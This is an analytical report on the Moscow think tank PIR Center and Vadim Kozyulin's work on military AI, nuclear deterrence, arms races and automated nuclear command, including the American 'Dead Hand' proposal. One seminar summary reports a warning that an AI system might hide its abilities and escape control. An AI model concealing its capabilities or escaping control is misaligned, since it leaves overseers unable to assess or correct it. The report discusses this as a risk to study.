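# PIR Center on military AI and strategic stability

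## What is PIR Center, and what has it published on military AI?

PIR Center is a think tank in Moscow that works on nuclear nonproliferation, arms control and international security. Since 2018 its authors, above all the political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, have warned of three dangers from military artificial intelligence: people may lose control over weapons, the balance between nuclear powers may become less stable, and machines may take over the intelligence and command work that leaders rely on when they decide about war. These authors are close to Russia's diplomatic service, which makes their warnings informative about Russian thinking but is also a reason to read them with some care.

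### The centre and the state

The centre began work in 1994 under Vladimir Orlov, its founding director. In *War, Peace and No Prophecies*, the introduction to its latest yearbook, Orlov calls the centre a compact nongovernmental institution for applied research. Most of that research is still on nuclear matters. The centre's list of current projects includes the future of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that might next seek nuclear weapons, and the uranium markets of the Sahel. New technology has long been a sideline. In its project description, *International Information Security, Cyber Threats, and Impact of Emerging Technologies*, the centre counts a 2001 monograph on information threats and a 2005 book on unmanned aircraft among the first Russian works on their subjects.

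PIR Center's main outlet is Security Index, which was a journal until 2016, then a series of short papers, and since 2024 a yearbook. The centre produces the yearbook with MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university, with which it formed a consortium in 2022. The joint project behind the second volume runs under Priority 2030, a Russian state programme that supports universities (PIR Center, *The digital edition of the Security Index Yearbook 2026-2027*, 2025). Contributors include Sergey Ryabkov, a serving deputy foreign minister. In May 2026 Vladimir Orlov presented the volume at a forum organised by Russia's Security Council (Orlov, *Remarks by Dr. Vladimir Orlov at the Presentation of the Security Index*, 2026).

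The centre has also worked with Western partners. It ran a project on nuclear risk with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which produced Zwack and Kosal (2020), a pair of essays in *Strategic (In)security* by a retired US general and an American political scientist. Kozyulin peer-reviewed them. The centre is nongovernmental in form but hardly distant from the government. A Croatian reader, in a letter Orlov quotes, valued the yearbook as both scholarship and positioning, which seems about right.

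### Kozyulin and Tseshkovskaya

Kozyulin worked in diplomacy and the arms trade before turning to AI. He graduated from MGIMO in 1990, worked in the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry and at the newspaper Moscow News, and for a time represented Kazspetsexport, a Kazakh state arms exporter, in Russia. His dissertation was on arms cooperation and stability in Central Asia. He has been with PIR Center since 1994, and in 2019 he directed its project on emerging technologies and global security.

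Today he is a consultant to the centre and a member of its executive board, and he holds a research post at the Diplomatic Academy, which trains Russian diplomats. The centre's older texts place the academy under the Foreign Ministry, but its 2026 releases place it within MGIMO. PIR Center's biography, *Vadim Kozyulin*, lists more than 300 publications and a seat on the State Duma's expert council on the law of war. It also links him to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), to whose final report he contributed in 2022, and to RAISE, a roundtable on AI, security and ethics at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

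Yulia Tseshkovskaya, the other commentator on the subject, holds a master's degree from MGIMO and worked at the centre from 2017 to 2020. She then moved into logistics technology and, according to PIR Center, is marketing manager at the Moscow company Evocargo. She has been on the centre's advisory board since 2024. The board has more than 80 members from research, government, business and the press, so membership does not make her a staff researcher. In 2023 she and Kozyulin joined the International AI Weapons Dialogue, an expert group.

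### The works, and what they rest on

PIR Center began discussing military AI before it had a theory of the subject. *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017) summarises a Security Index round table moderated by Kozyulin. The participants were lawyers, a Russian diplomat, a Chinese professor, the roboticist Albert Efimov of the Skolkovo Foundation, and Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Efimov thought it hard even to imagine robots that choose their own targets, while Wareham wanted a preventive ban on them. The discussion was almost entirely about the battlefield and the law that applies there, and the summary does not mention nuclear stability.

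The earliest securely dated statement of the wider scheme is an article Kozyulin published on 1 November 2018 with the Russian International Affairs Council, another Moscow think tank. The article sorts the threats from autonomous weapons into three groups. PIR Center also published a summary of a seminar with the Diplomatic Academy at which he presented the same classification. The seminar took place on 31 May, most likely in 2018 or 2019, so it may have preceded the article.

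His longest early paper on the subject, "Militarization of AI", followed in July 2019. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and two American institutes, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, held a workshop at UN headquarters that August with Swiss government funding. They commissioned one paper each from an American, a Chinese and a Russian point of view, and Kozyulin's is the Russian contribution to their resulting volume, *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Much of the paper is a guide to Russian institutions and programmes. It explains how the Russian military sorts combat robots into three generations: remotely controlled machines for orderly surroundings, machines with sensors that adapt to changing surroundings, and machines under AI control, which in 2019 existed only in laboratories. Kozyulin is also franker than one might expect given his affiliations,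 writing that security interests and technological rivalry give the Russian military a reason to postpone moral considerations.

*Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Military Sphere") (Kozyulin, 2019) is the Security Index report, published in Russian in November 2019. It is only a few pages long. It restates the three threats and introduces Kozyulin's term "technological dictate", by which he means the pressure that new technologies put on states to adopt them for war.

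The most recent long text is "Hacking the Future", a yearbook chapter that the centre's website carries without an author's name or a date. The yearbook's table of contents and Orlov's introduction both attribute it to Kozyulin, and the yearbook's digital edition appeared on 29 December 2025. The chapter is broader and looser than the 2019 texts. It covers the exploding pagers in Lebanon in September 2024, Israel's targeting software in Gaza, American command programmes, cybercrime, and the rules for all of these. It also includes a table of US companies' military technology contracts, which Kozyulin uses in his slides as well. According to a note, the author compiled the table from open sources, but no individual row has a source.

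Besides the chapter, PIR Center held two seminars on AI with MGIMO. PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) reports that at the first, Tseshkovskaya took students through the stages from narrow AI to superintelligence and emphasized the danger that a system might hide its abilities and escape control. This language comes from AI safety research, and little in Kozyulin's writing resembles it. PIR Center's *Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Kozyulin, speaking at the second seminar on 2 April 2026, emphasized instead that AI is a tool and that responsibility for killing with it lies solely with humans. According to PIR Center's *X Timerbaev Debates*, both served as experts in July 2026 when participants in the centre's summer school debated whether military AI is a strategic resource for Russia or a new threat to it.

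These works are policy papers, a survey chapter, slides and summaries of talks. They draw on official statements, press reports and manufacturers' publicity, and none reports an experiment, a simulation or original data. The UN workshop paper describes a Kalashnikov combat module as able to "gain targets and make decisions" without its operator, but this claim comes from the maker's side and Kozyulin does not test it. The short report of November 2019 cites one source, an interview that Vladimir Putin gave to an Italian newspaper. Kozyulin writes that the Israeli software Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets. His sources for the Lavender numbers are an Indian news site and a website's repost of a magazine investigation.

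These texts contain small errors, so individual facts need a second source before anyone relies on them. In the 2018 article, studies show that air and missile defence becomes twice as effective when it works with "EW" systems, spelled out as electronic warfare. In the 2019 paper, the same finding is about early warning systems, although one of the two institutes behind the research specialises in electronic warfare. Somebody probably expanded the abbreviation wrongly, and the difference matters a lot to a reader interested in nuclear risk. The full name of the Pentagon programme COMPASS also differs between the 2018 article and the yearbook chapter.

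The arguments can be good even where the evidence is thin, and the authors seldom overstate that evidence. Kozyulin ends his 2018 article by admitting that nobody yet knows how dangerous the new weapons are. Kosal, in the American essay, calls the effect of AI on strategic stability speculative and her own examples illustrative. Karasev (2020), in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, a study from the Moscow institute IMEMO that draws on Kozyulin's article, said there were then almost no specific examples of military uses of AI. The war in Gaza has since provided some examples in targeting, but none in nuclear forces.

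### The three groups of threats

**Loss of human control over weapons.** Kozyulin describes autonomous weapons as weapons that can hit targets on land, in the air or at sea without human participation. This description leaves open whether a person must be absent from the choice of target, the decision to fire, or both. The US Defense Department's definition, which Karasev quotes, is more exact. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, by the department's definition, attacks only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

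Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty against arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In December 2016 its members decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on them. The debate there centers on "meaningful human control", or how much say a person must keep over the use of force, and states do not agree on what the phrase means. The relevant law is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid harm to civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions in attack. Where no written rule applies, the Martens Clause of 1899 refers armies to the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

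Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can meet these duties and ask whom a court could hold liable when it fails. Some add that a machine cannot feel the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting. Kozyulin mostly reports these objections rather than arguing for them. In November 2019 he noted that this was the only one of his three problems that had drawn public attention.

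**Damage to strategic stability.** Kozyulin starts from the joint statement that the Soviet Union and the United States made at their Washington summit in June 1990. It described strategic stability as a relation between them in which neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. He divides strategic stability into two parts. *Crisis stability* means that neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to launch a first strike, even during a crisis. *Arms race stability* means that neither has an incentive to build up its strategic forces.

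Second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, keeps a crisis stable. If both sides have it, neither gains from a surprise attack. But if one side comes to believe that its missiles or submarines would not survive, it has a reason to use them early, and its rival, anticipating this, has a reason to strike even earlier. This fear can lead to war even if neither side wants one, so a technology can do harm merely by making the fear plausible. The same fear can also drive arms races, since a state that doubts its forces would survive will want more of them, or different ones.

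Kozyulin claims that military AI can upset strategic stability under any definition, chiefly by making nuclear forces easier to find and hit. He also points out that the 1990 formula covers only two countries' arsenals. Others have tried to broaden it. In 2016 Russia and China spoke of "global strategic stability", which, as Karasev explains, covers international security in general as well as nuclear forces. Kozyulin's 2018 article also broadens the concept, to include the spread of dangerous technology to non-state groups, disregard for international law and reduced transparency of military programmes. These are real worries, but only some of them affect anyone's incentive to strike first, and several of his examples, such as hypersonic missiles, are not AI. Jennifer Spindel, who introduced the UN workshop papers, observed that Kozyulin does not define AI.

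Kozyulin calls the transfer of military command and intelligence work to software "C3ISR outsourcing". C3ISR stands for command, control, communications, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Militaries use the abbreviation C4ISR, which also includes computers, but Kozyulin's texts of 2018 and 2019 leave them out. This work covers everything from collecting sensor data to issuing an order, including early warning, in which satellites, radars and staff detect a missile attack and report it to the leadership.

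He argues that faster weapons leave less time to judge a threat, and because people judge slowly, armies leave more of the sorting and assessing of information to software. In 2018 he cited two examples: Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses data with neural networks, and Diamond Shield, an air and missile defence system then under development at Lockheed Martin, which was to send each commander only the information useful to him. The risks he lists are too little time for a meaningful decision, weak human control over the situation, strategic choices that rest on algorithms, and neural networks that cannot explain their results in human language. All of this can happen without a robot firing a shot, because a person may give every order and still depend wholly on what the software has selected for him to see.

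This danger overlaps with the damage to strategic stability more than Kozyulin's division suggests, because a crisis is less stable when a leader has only minutes to respond to a warning he cannot check. The division is most useful for separating the debate about killer robots, which has a forum in Geneva, from the dangers to nuclear forces and command, which in 2019 had no forum that Kozyulin considered adequate.

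## How does PIR Center say AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and feed an arms race?

Kozyulin argues that military AI weakens nuclear deterrence by eroding second-strike capability, because it helps an attacker find the forces that would retaliate, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down what they launch. He also argues that trying to keep up draws states into an arms race that none of them can win. The evidence for the arms race argument is stronger. The ways he says AI weakens deterrence are all plausible, but most depend on a step he has not tested, and some would work in much the same way without AI.

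### Tracking missile submarines

Ballistic missile submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy in a surprise attack because the attacker does not know where they are. In his paper for the organisers of the 2019 UN workshop (UNODA, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center), Kozyulin expects fleets of robotic vessels to flood the oceans and follow these submarines. Unmanned ships are cheap and can stay at sea for months, so a navy could afford enough of them to watch every enemy submarine continuously. A state whose submarines were followed this way would have reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more missiles at other times.

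Kozyulin's example is Sea Hunter, an unmanned US ship. According to his slides of April 2026, it costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship and a fortieth as much to run. It can stay at sea for 90 days, reach 27 knots and travel 19,000 kilometres, and it would operate in groups of 10 to 15. By these figures, a group would cost as much to build as one to one and a half crewed ships, and less than half as much to run as a single crewed ship.

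The ship cannot do all of this at once. Spread over 90 days, its 19,000-kilometre range allows an average speed of less than five knots. At 27 knots it would use up that range in about 16 days, and probably sooner, since ships burn more fuel at speed. A slow pursuit may be enough while a submarine patrols quietly, but a nuclear-powered submarine does not run short of fuel and could outlast its pursuer. More importantly, the figures cover how long the ship can follow a submarine it has already found, but not how far away its sonar can hear one or how often it would lose the trail.

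The slides also include other vessels. The US Navy has ordered five of Boeing's Orca unmanned submarines for $274.4 million. The Orca finished its acceptance tests in December 2023. The German Navy has tried out the Israeli BlueWhale, which can spend 30 days at sea and travels at seven knots under water. Navies clearly want such machines, but their orders are not evidence that the oceans are becoming transparent.

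Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examine the general argument in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025). They agree that autonomy and better surveillance can help a state locate and destroy nuclear forces, including submarines. But the attacker would still face hardened and scattered targets, and they expect key parts of technologically advanced states' second-strike forces to remain survivable in the near term. Smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, are more exposed. They also think worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

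If they are right, the submarine argument is weakest for Russia and the United States, the two countries that the 1990 definition of strategic stability covered, and stronger for some of the countries it left out. But they base this judgement on the strategic literature, and they also report no measurements of detection at sea.

AI may also help the side that is hiding, but Kozyulin considers only how it helps the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may make military deception more effective rather than give commanders a perfect view of the battlefield. At sea, AI could make decoys good enough to send a drone ship after the wrong target.

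### Command posts, missile shields and spacecraft

A state can also lose its ability to retaliate with its missiles intact if the order to fire never reaches the crews. In the UN workshop paper, Kozyulin uses the example of the B61-12, a precise, low-yield American nuclear bomb. He reasons that if AI improves targeting and coordination, small warheads could destroy command and communication sites that once required large ones, including sites that control nuclear forces and monitor space. Precise conventional weapons might also destroy these sites, and swarms of cheap drones could map a command network and attack its key points. A leader can more easily order an attack that causes less destruction, so the other side has more reason to fear one and to fire before it loses contact with its forces. AI matters to this argument only if it improves targeting and coordination, since the B61-12 is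 already precise without it.

Other analysts take the danger seriously. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, argues that the greatest threat is possible strikes on the ground and space systems that control nuclear forces. Stefanovich works at IMEMO, the Moscow institute that also published Karasev's study. The SIPRI researchers explain that even a limited strike could be misread because American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. An enemy who disables them to win a conventional war may appear to be preparing a nuclear one.

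The war in Ukraine has come closest to a real test of these risks. The same researchers report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has not responded to the strikes with nuclear weapons. Cheap conventional drones have nonetheless reached parts of a large nuclear force. This is closer to Kozyulin's example of drone swarms than to his example of the B61-12.

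Missile defence threatens a country's ability to retaliate because it can intercept missiles after launch. Even a defence too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles a country has left after a first strike, so that country may suspect its rival of planning one. Kozyulin points out in the workshop paper that the American Aegis system already automates launch and targeting, and that AI could improve missile defence by linking satellites, radars and command posts. The Russian military has repeatedly said that American defences do not threaten its nuclear forces, but he finds that doubts grow as interceptors become more numerous and capable. Russia responded by speeding up work on new weapons, mainly hypersonic missiles, whose speed and manoeuvrability make them hard to intercept. He concludes that the contest between automated defence and automated attack further undermines stability.

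Stefanovich agrees about how the contest began, and adds that Washington then cited the new Russian weapons to justify developing its own arsenal. But he disagrees about the effect, arguing that Russian hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilising than destabilising, presumably because a missile that can get through missile defences restores confidence in retaliation. An American planner might see it differently. Either way, the dispute is about missile defence, and AI has at most intensified it.

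The last of these mechanisms concerns unmanned spacecraft such as the X-37B, a small reusable American spaceplane. Kozyulin argues that other militaries cannot be sure what it is for, so they prepare for the worst and develop defences against craft that might disable their satellites. He does not claim that the X-37B carries weapons. He cites reports that France planned to fit its Syracuse communications satellites with cameras and with blinding lasers or machine guns. The danger to deterrence is that a country that fears for its missile-warning satellites may doubt that it would see an attack coming. The argument about secrecy in orbit is sound, but he does not explain what AI contributes to it.

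### Technological dictate

Kozyulin calls the pressure behind all these programmes "technological dictate". In his November 2019 report, he attributes it to the fear that a state that falls behind may never catch up. He applies the term to many technologies, from lasers and hypersonic flight to cyborg insects, and predicts that the pressure will cost humanity colossal sums that could have been spent on reducing poverty or protecting the environment.

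In the 2026 slides he speaks of "technological predetermination". In his account, railways, the telegraph and conscription led to the Schlieffen Plan of 1905, Germany's design for a short war of encirclement, and then to the slide into the First World War. Tanks led to armoured warfare, and lasers, sensors and supercomputers led to the American Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983. This history is too tidy, because governments and general staffs chose how to use the technology available to them. His own table lists a British officer as well as a German one as originators of armoured warfare, yet only Germany opened the Second World War with it.

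The term aptly describes how Russian leaders think. In *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study of Russian defence AI, Zysk (2023) found that they consider developing AI a necessity because they hope it will narrow the gap with the West and fear that an adversary's AI will upset the strategic balance. Kozyulin shares some of this thinking. In the workshop paper, he writes that Russia should not economize on military AI, because doing so could lead to a catastrophic strategic loss. This advice is odd given his view that nobody can win the race, but it is what his theory predicts.

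Kozyulin thinks nobody can win the arms race because no state can now hold the position the United States had in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In the 2019 report he argues that no technological lead can make a country safe any longer, since even a weak opponent can do enormous damage to an interdependent world, for instance by cyberattack. He has since become less sure, and in 2026 he lists among the causes of the arms race technologies that could bring "strategic invulnerability", which is very close to what he had ruled out.

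Some American writers also take the possibility seriously. Perry World House cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike.

According to Kozyulin, states that fall behind look for a cheaper and more destructive way to stay safe, which the workshop paper calls a "loser strategy". His main example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a thermonuclear warhead, with a yield he puts at up to 100 megatons, to an enemy's ports and coastal cities. He also mentions the Skiff, a nuclear missile that sits on the ocean floor. Zysk's findings support the general point, since Russian officials admit that competing symmetrically with NATO would take a long time with their limited resources, and they hope breakthrough technologies will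 bring advantages sooner.

Poseidon fits the argument about arms races better than the one about crises. It is a highly destructive new weapon, and SIPRI's researchers note that it will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. But because no missile shield can stop it, it also makes retaliation more certain, which by the logic of the 1990 definition reduces the incentive to strike first.

This may be why Kozyulin has narrowed his claim. His latest slides, from April 2026, define both crisis stability and arms race stability, but his conclusions about stability mention only the second. He says that military AI can undermine arms race stability, that signs of a new arms race are visible, and that space is becoming an arena of military confrontation. He has not necessarily abandoned the claim about crisis stability, because a state that believed itself invulnerable would also have less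 to fear from striking first.

### The spending figures

The evidence for an arms race is mostly spending figures. According to Kozyulin's slides, the US military budget rose 26.4% between 2010 and 2024, from $691.2 billion to $873.5 billion. Spending on military research and development rose 129.1%, from $63.3 billion to $145.0 billion, raising its share of the budget from 9.2% to 16.6%. He adds that the Pentagon requested $179 billion for research in 2026.

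The arithmetic is correct, but the slide gives no source for the series, and the dollars appear to be unadjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by more than 40% in those years. In real terms, the total budget shrank while research spending still grew by more than half, which makes the shift towards future weapons look sharper. In a 2025 article, Kozyulin and a co-author reported a smaller shift in the same direction, with American funding for military research rising 24% between 2012 and 2021 and procurement funding falling 6.4%.

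None of these figures isolates spending on AI, because the same budget also pays for hypersonic missiles, fighter aircraft and satellites. Paul Scharre, the American contributor to the UN workshop volume, doubted in 2019 that the competition in AI resembled earlier arms races, in which countries spent ever more on battleships or nuclear weapons. Budgets don't measure his greater worry, that armies would cut corners on safety to field a system first.

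Kozyulin's main figure for Russia is almost certainly useless. Russia declared to the United Nations that it spent 687 million rubles, or about $11 million, on military research in 2016. Kozyulin used this number in 2019 and again in April 2026. The slides list Russia at 10 million euros, behind Turkey at 27 million and Italy at 51 million, although neither of those countries was developing anything like Poseidon.

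His own 2019 paper contains enough evidence to reject the declared figure. He warns that Russia does not publish some of its spending, and puts secret and top-secret spending in the draft 2019 budget at 3 trillion rubles, more than 4,000 times the declared sum. Not all of that is research, but he also reports that Russia would spend up to 90 billion rubles over six years on a national AI project, about 20 times the declared military research budget each year. The declared sum is about 0.02% of the $48 billion that Putin gave for Russian defence spending in 2019, while the equivalent American share is 16.6%. The United States surely outspends Russia on military research, but not by the factor of several thousand that these declarations imply. The 2026 table repeats the figure without the warning about secrecy.

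His premise about total military spending is also out of date. In 2019 Kozyulin wrote that Russia had been cutting military spending steadily since 2017 and plainly lacked the money for an arms race, though he allowed that circumstances might force it to take part. Russian military spending has risen steeply since 2022 because Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and American research and AI had little to do with the increase.

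Money may now be a smaller obstacle than shortages of skilled people and parts. Zysk writes that the war has worsened several problems, including the emigration of specialists, the loss of foreign technology and unpredictable funding. The 2025 article mentions sanctions, a faster brain drain since February 2022 and growing dependence on Chinese equipment.

These obstacles are also relevant to a Russian plan that Kozyulin described in 2019, which called for about 30% of military equipment to be remotely controlled by 2025. He cited a newspaper article with a headline about the Defence Ministry spending money on combat robots without success. In 2023, Zysk was still highly uncertain whether Russia could adopt military AI broadly in the short or medium term, although she did not dismiss its ambitions.

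It is hard to tell whether Russia has met the target, because Kozyulin does not explain what the 30% is a share of. If every small drone at the front counts as equipment, Russia may have come close to the target or even passed it. If the plan meant tanks, artillery and ships, a force that was 30% remotely controlled would look very different from the one fighting in Ukraine. The plan is evidence of what the General Staff wanted rather than a measure of what Russia has.

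### Does the effect depend on what states believe?

Kozyulin mostly infers what governments will want from what machines can do. Stefanovich rejects this reasoning. He argues that no new technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising, because much depends on how states use it and how their rivals respond, and the perceived scale of the threat is crucial. In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) compare how Americans and Russians talk about the subject and similarly argue that AI's effect on stability depends on how states interpret it.

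On this view, Kozyulin's argument holds even if Sea Hunter cannot follow a submarine, so long as the Russian navy believes that it can. But this view also weakens his claim that technology dictates. If the harm comes from belief, better information could undo some of it, and exaggerated accounts of what weapons can do, including manufacturers' accounts, could make it worse. Actual capabilities still matter, because a government may believe its submarines are safe when they are not. The SIPRI researchers combine the two approaches, arguing that better sensors and weapons can make nuclear forces more vulnerable and that the perception of vulnerability creates the pressure to act first.

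Kozyulin worries that AI will make states doubt their ability to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests that the doubt may come first, and that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. The two claims are compatible, and together they describe a loop in which a state that doubts its ability to retaliate automates, which makes its rival doubt its own. On Horowitz's account, however, a state with secure forces can stay out of the loop, which Kozyulin's dictate does not allow for.

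### AI and nuclear weapons in the two Koreas

By 2025 Kozyulin had come to think AI might equal nuclear weapons. He and Lidiya Sidorova, a colleague at the Diplomatic Academy, set out this view in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Power Potential*, which compares a nuclear state weak in AI with a non-nuclear state strong in it. They give each country a score out of 100 based on nine measures, including troops, military spending, population and quality of government. South Korea scores 32 and North Korea 20.5.

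They then double the score of any state with nuclear weapons, following a formula that Clifford German published in 1960. Finally they multiply by one plus an index of AI development that runs from zero to one:

- South Korea: 32 × (1 + 0.484) = 47.5
- North Korea: 20.5 × 2 × (1 + 0.242) = 50.9

They conclude that South Korea's technology almost makes up for its lack of nuclear weapons. Their formula guarantees a result like this, because a perfect AI score doubles a country's power exactly as a nuclear arsenal does. They acknowledge that this equality is an assumption. To support it, they quote Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells advanced software for warfare. Karp compared such software to tactical nuclear weapons used against an opponent with only conventional ones.

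The index's inputs are also weak. With no data on North Korean AI available, North Korea was assigned half of South Korea's score. If its true score were below about 0.16, South Korea would come out ahead. The index also doesn't measure military AI. About 0.41 of South Korea's 0.484 comes from general scores for innovation, adoption of technology and cybersecurity, while military research contributes 0.004.

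He and Sidorova write in the article that AI could in some scenarios have a disarming effect, and that it faces no taboo like the one that has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. They also think those who lag behind in AI will have to rely on the most inhumane means available: nuclear, anti-satellite and cyber weapons, and perhaps biological ones.

Yet the formula cannot account for the danger he has warned about since 2018. If South Korean or American AI made it possible to find and destroy North Korea's missiles, its arsenal would be worth less. But in the formula, the arsenal doubles North Korea's power no matter how good its enemies become at finding it.

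## Does PIR Center expect machines to take over decisions about nuclear war?

In 2019 Kozyulin thought machines would probably take over decisions about nuclear war, but he gave no date. He expected software to take over one stage of the work after another until the people in charge had little left to decide. His evidence for the early stages is fairly good, but his only evidence for the last stage, the decision to use nuclear weapons, is an American proposal that the Pentagon's own AI chief rejected. By 2026 he was talking less about machines that make decisions and more about the people who must answer for them, and Tseshkovskaya had become more worried than he was.

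### From sorting information to choosing a response

In his November 2019 report, Kozyulin writes that AI so far only assists people, by collecting and analysing information and preparing it for whoever decides. Next, he writes, it will draft courses of action for that person to choose from. Meanwhile, events are speeding up, leaving less time to assess a threat and respond. At some point, he reasons, the person slows the process down, and the technology makes it necessary to hand the decision to an automatic system too.

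In his paper for the UNODA, Stanley Center and Stimson Center workshop, he adds that handing the assessment of threats to a machine may be a "purely technical unwitting" step rather than a military or political decision. For example, a ministry might improve the software that filters radar reports and later cut the staff who used to check them, without anyone asking the president whether a machine should judge if the country is under attack. The president would still give the order to fire, but he would be relying on a machine's judgement that he had no time to check.

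Most of this is prediction. Kozyulin's factual claims are more modest. He says that no soldier or politician in the world would admit that AI makes strategic decisions, for example in early warning, and that the only AI in existence in 2019 was "weak" AI. Officials' unwillingness to admit it is poor evidence of whether AI makes such decisions. He qualifies the later steps with "presumably" or "perhaps" and expects them to come with stronger AI.

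He also reports that the Russian military was reluctant. Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, warned of design errors, physical damage and hostile software, and thought it almost impossible to write algorithms that suit every combat situation. Burenok would let AI only prepare the initial information for a commander, so he evidently believed that an army could stop at the first stage. Kozyulin doubts this because better software and time pressure in a crisis give armies reasons to go further.

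Russian thinking has since moved some way in the direction he predicted. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025), a study of AI and Russian ideas about deterrence, quotes experts from a Defence Ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that Russia should "definitely" use AI to support decisions about its strategic nuclear forces. They wanted it to analyse the changing military and political situation and leave the final decision to officials. Their proposal stays within Burenok's limit, but it brings AI into nuclear decisions, where a mistake in the initial information could do the most harm.

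### The military systems he cites

Kozyulin's Russian example is the National Defense Operations Center, which opened in Moscow in 2014 and gives Russia centralized control of its armed forces. Its software monitors open sources, simulates how world events may develop and automatically prepares recommendations. In his 2026 slides, Kozyulin calls it a giant nervous system and credits it with 236 petabytes of storage and 16 petaflops of computing speed, compared with 12 petabytes and 5 petaflops for its Pentagon counterpart. He gives no source or date for these figures, and a remark about managing combat in Syria suggests that they are old. They also measure only the system's capacity, not how often generals follow its recommendations or whether they should. Drawing on the analyst Samuel Bendett, Zatsepina writes only that AI tools for modelling crises and generating options could become integral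 to the centre.

Project Maven shows the first stage more clearly. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017, when, according to Kozyulin, analysts spent 80% of their working hours just looking at images. Its software finds targets in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Kozyulin writes that the amount of information the project passed to American commanders grew tenfold in a year and reached a petabyte in 2024. He puts its long-term budget at $13 billion on one slide and lists a $1.3 billion Palantir contract for Maven on another. The two figures may cover different things, or one may have a misplaced decimal point.

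The American programme COMPASS is closer to the second stage, in which software drafts options. It deals with the "grey zone", conflict that is sharper than ordinary rivalry between states but falls short of war. One part of the software is designed to infer an opponent's aims and strategy, and another to assess the opponent's actions. An interface then suggests probing moves to the operator and tracks how the opponent reacts. Automating this is risky because a probe can provoke the crisis it was supposed to clarify. The slides describe what COMPASS is meant to do, and the yearbook chapter on PIR Center's website treats it as already in use, but neither contains evidence that commanders have relied on it.

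Kozyulin defines military agents as systems that can set goals, plan and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human control. He lists battle management, planning operations and coordinating drone swarms as uses, and says the Pentagon's 2026 strategy gives priority to Agent Network, which he describes as a programme of experiments. None of the American programmes he describes here concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons.

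He compares the last stage to trading on a stock exchange. A trading robot can alert a person who then makes the trade, or it can trade alone, and an exchange confirms its orders in about three milliseconds. Presumably no one decided to exclude people from this kind of trading, but anyone who waited for a person lost money. War is more dangerous than a stock market in that no referee can call time out, as Jennifer Spindel points out in her introduction to the UN workshop papers. But the comparison is too pessimistic about the need for speed. A slow trader loses the trade, while a country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for better information and still retaliate.

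### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Kozyulin's only evidence about nuclear weapons is that Americans had recently raised the question of an automatic launch system like Russia's Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. He names no source, but the date and subject fit Lowther and McGiffin (2019), *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published three months before his report. They argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was rapidly reducing the time American leaders would have to detect a launch, choose a response and order it, and that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI might make the existing command system too slow. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin thus start from the same premise as Kozyulin but recommend what he fears.

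The proposal was never government policy. In September 2019 Breaking Defense (2019) reported the response of General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center: "No. We do not." His centre had no part in modernising nuclear command and was starting with low-risk projects, such as predicting faults in helicopter engines. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, admitted that the earlier article's title was meant to be provocative and that most of the interest in the article had been critical. The episode shows that time pressure can lead serious people to propose automation, and that a government can reject such a proposal.

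Perimeter itself would have been a better example, but Kozyulin says almost nothing about it. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to launch. It did not use AI, and on this account people still took part in the launch. According to the Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Russia still uses Perimeter.

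A system of this kind could even ease the pressure that Kozyulin describes. A leader who knows that his country will retaliate even if he is dead has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the system itself could make a mistake when nobody senior is left to correct it.

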